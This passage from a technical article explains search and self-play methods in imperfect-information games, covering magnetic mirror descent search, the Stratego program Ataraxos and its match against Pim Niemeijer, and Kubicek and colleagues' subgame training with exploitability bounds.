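The same paper tested magnetic mirror descent search in two games with almost no public information, phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex on a 3 × 3 board. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of the board without seeing the opponent's stones. The blueprint played at random, and the program kept only ten sampled histories to represent its beliefs. If none of the ten fitted its observations, the program played the blueprint.

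The researchers estimated exploitability by training a neural network for 10 million steps to beat each program. The figures, on a scale from 0 to 100, are lower bounds because the network may not find the best response. The table also includes programs that learned by self-play and didn't search. PPO is a standard policy-gradient method, and NFSP is a neural-network form of fictitious play.

| Program | Dark Hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe |
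|---|---|---|
| Random play | 74 | 78 |
| Random play with search | 50 | 50 |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 100 | 90 |
| NFSP, 10 million steps | 59 | 78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 1 million steps | 34 | 37 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 10 million steps | 20 | 15 |

Search reduced the exploitability of random play by about a third. The result was better than PPO or NFSP after 10 million training steps, but clearly worse than magnetic mirror descent after only 1 million. Search also tended to improve the magnetic mirror descent strategy in direct play, but the researchers didn't measure how it changed that strategy's exploitability. The experiment therefore shows a large gain only for a very bad blueprint.

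The steps were also large. With the random blueprint, the step size was 50 and α was 0.01, so an action worth 0.1 more than another became 28 times as likely. The search came fairly close to always picking the best action, which may be reasonable when the blueprint is random play. With the trained blueprint, the step size was 10 and the magnet was stronger.

### How Ataraxos learned

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of search to a much stronger blueprint. Ataraxos has one neural network that arranges its pieces and another that chooses its moves. Both start with no knowledge of strategy and learn together from the results of self-play games, which begin from the first network's setups.

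Ataraxos uses weaker regularisation and smaller updates as it gets stronger during training. The regularisation penalises the move network for straying from a magnet policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then one of its moves at random. The setup network instead gets a bonus for varied arrangements. Ataraxos limits the size of its updates in several ways, including a penalty for changing its strategy too much at once.

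The regularisation had to be reduced at the right pace. The program was left weak if this happened too slowly. Reducing it too quickly gave fast early progress, but the program's play became predictable, and it then could learn little more and was often easy to exploit. Sokota and colleagues compare the regularisation to an energy reserve that training can use up too soon.

Unlike ReBeL and Student of Games, Ataraxos doesn't search in its practice games. Sokota and colleagues tried it, but searching slowed the games down too much to be worthwhile. They suspect that in Stratego the number of games matters more than their quality, because the program has to learn to play from so many pairs of starting arrangements. The final run consisted of 163 million finished games.

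Training was fast because the simulator runs entirely on graphics processors, at about 10 million moves per second on each. The move network also trained only on the moves whose outcomes differed most from what it had predicted, at most a quarter of the total. This made each round of training 2.5 times as fast and improved the final strength, for reasons that Sokota and colleagues don't yet understand.

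Training Ataraxos took one week on 16 GPUs, plus four days on four of them for a network used only in search. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000. They estimate that DeepNash, a Stratego program DeepMind published in 2022, would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train at 2025 prices. DeepNash also learned by regularised self-play, but used essentially no search. It won 42 of 50 counted games on a website that, according to Sokota and colleagues, most strong players had already left. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer runs.

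### One move by Ataraxos

The extra network predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time. The researchers trained it on games between copies of the finished program. During training, they randomly switched off parts of the network to make it more reliable in positions that only other kinds of players would reach.

Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It samples possible sets of hidden pieces from this network. The number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
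2. It plays out 1,000 continuations, covering every combination of a legal move and a sampled set. Each is 40 moves long, and the move network chooses for both players after the first move.
3. It averages the move network's predicted results at the ends of these continuations. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.
4. It applies one step of magnetic mirror descent and draws its move from the new mixture.

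In the notation above, α is 0.002 and the penalty for moving away from the move network's mixture has a weight of 0.02, which means a step size of 50. Suppose two moves are equally likely under both the network and the magnet, and the search estimates that one is worth 0.05 more, or 2.5 percentage points in expected score. The update then raises that move's probability from 50% to 91%.

This is a larger change than Ataraxos would make in training, but Sokota and colleagues give two reasons why it is acceptable. The step changes only the probabilities for the current move, whereas a network update also changes play in other positions. The search also uses far more computation per position to estimate values than training does.

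The procedure does not account for how the actual opponent plays. The sampled pieces, continuations and predicted results all come from self-play, so the averages estimate each move's value in a game between two copies of Ataraxos. The learning algorithm would use the same kind of estimate for its next step, but the program then relies on the penalties to avoid tailoring its play too closely to an imaginary opponent.

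### What the search adds

Sokota and colleagues measured this reliance by changing one setting at a time and playing each version against a fixed reference opponent. The table gives Elo ratings with 95% intervals.

| Version | Elo | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2095 (2091–2100) | 0.004 |
| Full search | 2218 (2177–2266) | 1.26 |
| 200 continuations of 10 moves | 2169 (2153–2186) | 0.26 |
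| Full search, no magnet | 2174 (2138–2215) | 1.26 |
| Full search, no penalty for leaving the network's mixture | 1733 (1701–1761) | 1.26 |

The full search adds 123 Elo points, or an expected score of about 67% against the network alone. A search that takes a fifth of the time adds 74. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo can understate differences in strength in Stratego because players randomize so much.

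Without the penalty for moving away from the network's mixed strategy, the program fell 362 points below the network it was meant to improve. It played close to a best response to its own network, and Sokota and colleagues found that what it learned about that network's quirks didn't carry over to other opponents. This is the clearest large-scale evidence that the search depends on limiting the step, not just on sampling. Removing the magnet made little difference by comparison, and the intervals with and without it overlap.

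More computation can improve the estimates of the action values, but it can't extend the search beyond a single step. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how much Ataraxos can gain. They suggest using ideas from knowledge-limited subgame solving, the approach behind Obscuro, to build a search that keeps improving with more time.

### The match with Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one, a score of 85%. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and the games took place over three weeks, so he had time to prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

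If the games were independent and the players equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 matches. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer could change his play as he learned about the program, but that should have worked in his favor. The 20 games show that Ataraxos was the stronger player, but they don't rule out a weakness that someone could find by playing it for longer. At the world championship a few weeks later, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against the players attending.

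Ataraxos used its search throughout the match, so the result doesn't show how the move network would have done alone. The measured gain of 123 points from search suggests that most of the program's strength came from training. Libratus, by contrast, got most of its advantage from search.

The work appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), the work's senior author, Gabriele Farina, says the algorithms "can provably perform this challenging task so well". The support for this claim is the system's results in play, because the theorem about small steps applies only to cooperative games. Zewe reports that the system also beat top human players in games with different rules, and Sokota and colleagues trained versions for Hanabi and for Barrage Stratego, a shorter form of Stratego.

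### Training for many steps during play

Kubicek and colleagues set out to remove the single-step limit. At each decision, their program copies the blueprint's network and trains the copy on games that start from the current situation, using the same policy-gradient algorithm that produced the blueprint. It discards the changes after the game. In early tests without this reset, what the network learned in one subgame carried over to other situations and weakened its play there.

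They tried both unsafe solving and the re-solving gadget. Earlier programs built the gadget game explicitly, which requires listing every starting situation. Here the gadget exists only in how the program samples games and trains:

1. A belief network samples a starting history in proportion to the probabilities of chance and the searching player, leaving out the opponent's.
2. The program plays the game to its end with the copied network choosing for both players.
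3. A small temporary network gives the probability that the opponent would have entered the subgame. The result of the sampled game provides the value of entering, and the blueprint's own value estimate serves as the opt-out value.
4. The program updates the temporary network from these two values. It then updates the copied network, scaling the update by the probability of entering.

The belief network generates a history one action at a time, including random events, given what the player or an onlooker has seen. It learns from ordinary self-play, where the opponent's choices affect how often each history occurs. To cancel that effect for the gadget, each example is weighted by the inverse of the opponent's contribution to its probability. The program keeps training the belief network during play because the right distribution changes with the strategy.

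This design also explains the choice of the re-solving gadget, which gives the opponent only two options, so the temporary network needs just two outputs. In max-margin solving, the opponent chooses among all possible starting information sets, and in a large game nobody knows in advance how many there are.

The program departs from the gadget's theorem in two ways, which weakens the guarantee. The theorem requires the opt-out values to be what a best-responding opponent could earn, but the program estimates what the opponent earns when both players follow the blueprint, much as DeepStack does with its self-play values. The theorem also requires the solver to reach an equilibrium of the gadget game, and the program may run out of time first.

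### How far a fixed magnet lets the strategy move

For unsafe solving, Kubicek and colleagues rely on a magnet that stays fixed at the blueprint. Let ε be the exploitability of the blueprint, here the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from it, and let η be the weight of the penalty. (This is the weight that earlier formulas call α.) They prove that the equilibrium of the penalized game satisfies

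KL(π₁, ρ₁) + KL(π₂, ρ₂) ≤ ε/η,

where π₁ and π₂ are the players' new strategies and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their blueprint strategies.

The reason is that, in this equilibrium, neither player would gain by going back to the blueprint. Each player's improvement in payoff from having left it must therefore be at least as large as their penalty. Adding the two conditions and cancelling the payoff they share gives

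η · [KL(π₁, ρ₁) + KL(π₂, ρ₂)] ≤ u(π₁, ρ₂) − u(ρ₁, π₂),

where u is player 1's payoff. The right-hand side compares two cases in which only one player has left the blueprint, and it can't exceed ε.

Strategies that are close in this sense also have similar payoffs. A standard inequality limits the total difference between two mixtures to √(2 · KL). If ‖R‖ is the largest payoff in the game, the exploitability of the new strategies is then at most

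ε + ‖R‖ · √(4ε/η).

If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, ε is zero and the strategy doesn't change. Ordinary unsafe solving doesn't guarantee this. For any other blueprint, the bound is weak. With ε = 0.01, η = 0.2 and ‖R‖ = 1, it is 0.01 + √0.2, or about 0.46, which is 46 times the blueprint's exploitability. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.02 with the same penalty would require a blueprint with an exploitability of about 0.00002. A stronger penalty tightens the bound but leaves less room for improvement.

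The bound also applies only to the game the program solves. If that is a subgame, exploitability in the whole game can rise by more than the bound. For example, a blueprint for ordinary rock-paper-scissors might have the first mover play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, and the second mover play each a third of the time. The second mover then solves the subgame after the first mover's choice, with η = 0.2. Rock is worth −0.04 to the second mover, paper 0 and scissors 0.04, so the second mover's probabilities become 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. Within the subgame, the most the second mover could still gain falls from 0.040 to 0.035. In the whole game, the second mover's strategy was unbeatable before the update, but now loses an average of 0.07 points a game to a first mover who always plays rock.

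The magnet still prevents most of the damage, since the subgame's exact solution is "always scissors", which loses a full point. One mirror descent step of size 5 from the blueprint, without a separate magnet, would also give the new mixture. So at a single decision with fixed values, training to convergence against a fixed magnet gives the same policy as taking one damped step. Training for longer matters when there are later decisions to improve or when the opponent can respond differently.

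Kubicek and colleagues argue that a strong blueprint is usually close to optimal within each subgame too, so the penalty outweighs the small possible gains and the strategy hardly moves. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. The limit on how far a strategy moves has one advantage over opt-out values, since it holds in knowledge-limited subgames without extra conditions. However, both this limit and their bound on exploitability cover strategies that assign probabilities to complete plans or sequences of actions, whereas the networks learn a separate mixture of actions for each decision.

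### Exploitability in small games

In experiments on rock-paper-scissors and a matching game, the blueprints were within 0.02 of an equilibrium, so almost any change would make them worse. Unsafe solving with a fixed magnet stayed close to the equilibrium. When the magnet followed the strategy, as it does in ordinary training, the strategy drifted towards a best response that an opponent could easily beat. With the gadget, exploitability first rose, because the temporary network starts out random, and then settled slightly above the blueprint's.

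Kubicek and colleagues next experimented with Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 2 × 2 board. For each game, they took blueprints from the beginning, middle and end of training. They then searched at every decision for two, five or ten seconds, combined the results into one strategy and computed its exploitability.

All the methods improved highly exploitable blueprints, and the gadget improved them most. In earlier tests with CFR, unsafe solving had often done better than the gadget. The result reversed here partly because the fixed magnet held unsafe solving back. Kubicek and colleagues also point out that their learning algorithm keeps every action's probability above zero, so the opponent enters the subgame at least occasionally, as in the refined gadget.

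With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, the gadget seemed to increase exploitability slightly, even when the program had more time. Early searches may have stopped before reaching an equilibrium, and later searches build on their errors. The estimated opt-out values, the belief network and the sampled games also add noise. Sampling error can therefore undo a method's theoretical guarantee when the blueprint leaves little to improve.

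### Battleship and the comparison with a single step

In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues could only measure results in direct play. They used ten-card Goofspiel and two sizes of Battleship, including one on a 7 × 7 board with four ships. The opponent was a blueprint from a separate training run, so that the search couldn't benefit from knowing the opponent's strategy. The opponent had the same 10 or 30 seconds per decision as the search, which it spent on further training from the start of the game.

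A player that trained on the current situation won over 80% of Battleship games against an opponent that didn't. Unsafe solving often did better than the gadget despite having less protection, possibly because the gadget scales each update by the probability that the opponent enters the subgame, which slows learning when that probability is low. Both methods also clearly outperformed the blueprint against a hand-written Battleship player that uses the tactics of strong human players.

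All the methods that trained for many steps beat update-equivalent search, which gave only a marginal gain in Battleship. This supports the idea that a single step limits what search can achieve, but it doesn't show that the new method would make Ataraxos stronger. Kubicek and colleagues modified update-equivalent search to use all the available time to sample more games and estimate action values more precisely. A single step gains little from that much time, and Ataraxos needs only 1.26 seconds per move. Their published settings also list no separate step size for update-equivalent search, although Ataraxos gained or lost hundreds of points depending on how closely the search stayed to its network's policy.

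Kubicek and colleagues say they aren't trying to show that their approach outperforms all earlier ones. Nobody has yet tested it in Stratego, where games run to hundreds of moves. Playing many games to the end at every decision would take a long time, and they suggest stopping the games early and estimating the results with a learned value function, as Ataraxos already does after 40 moves.
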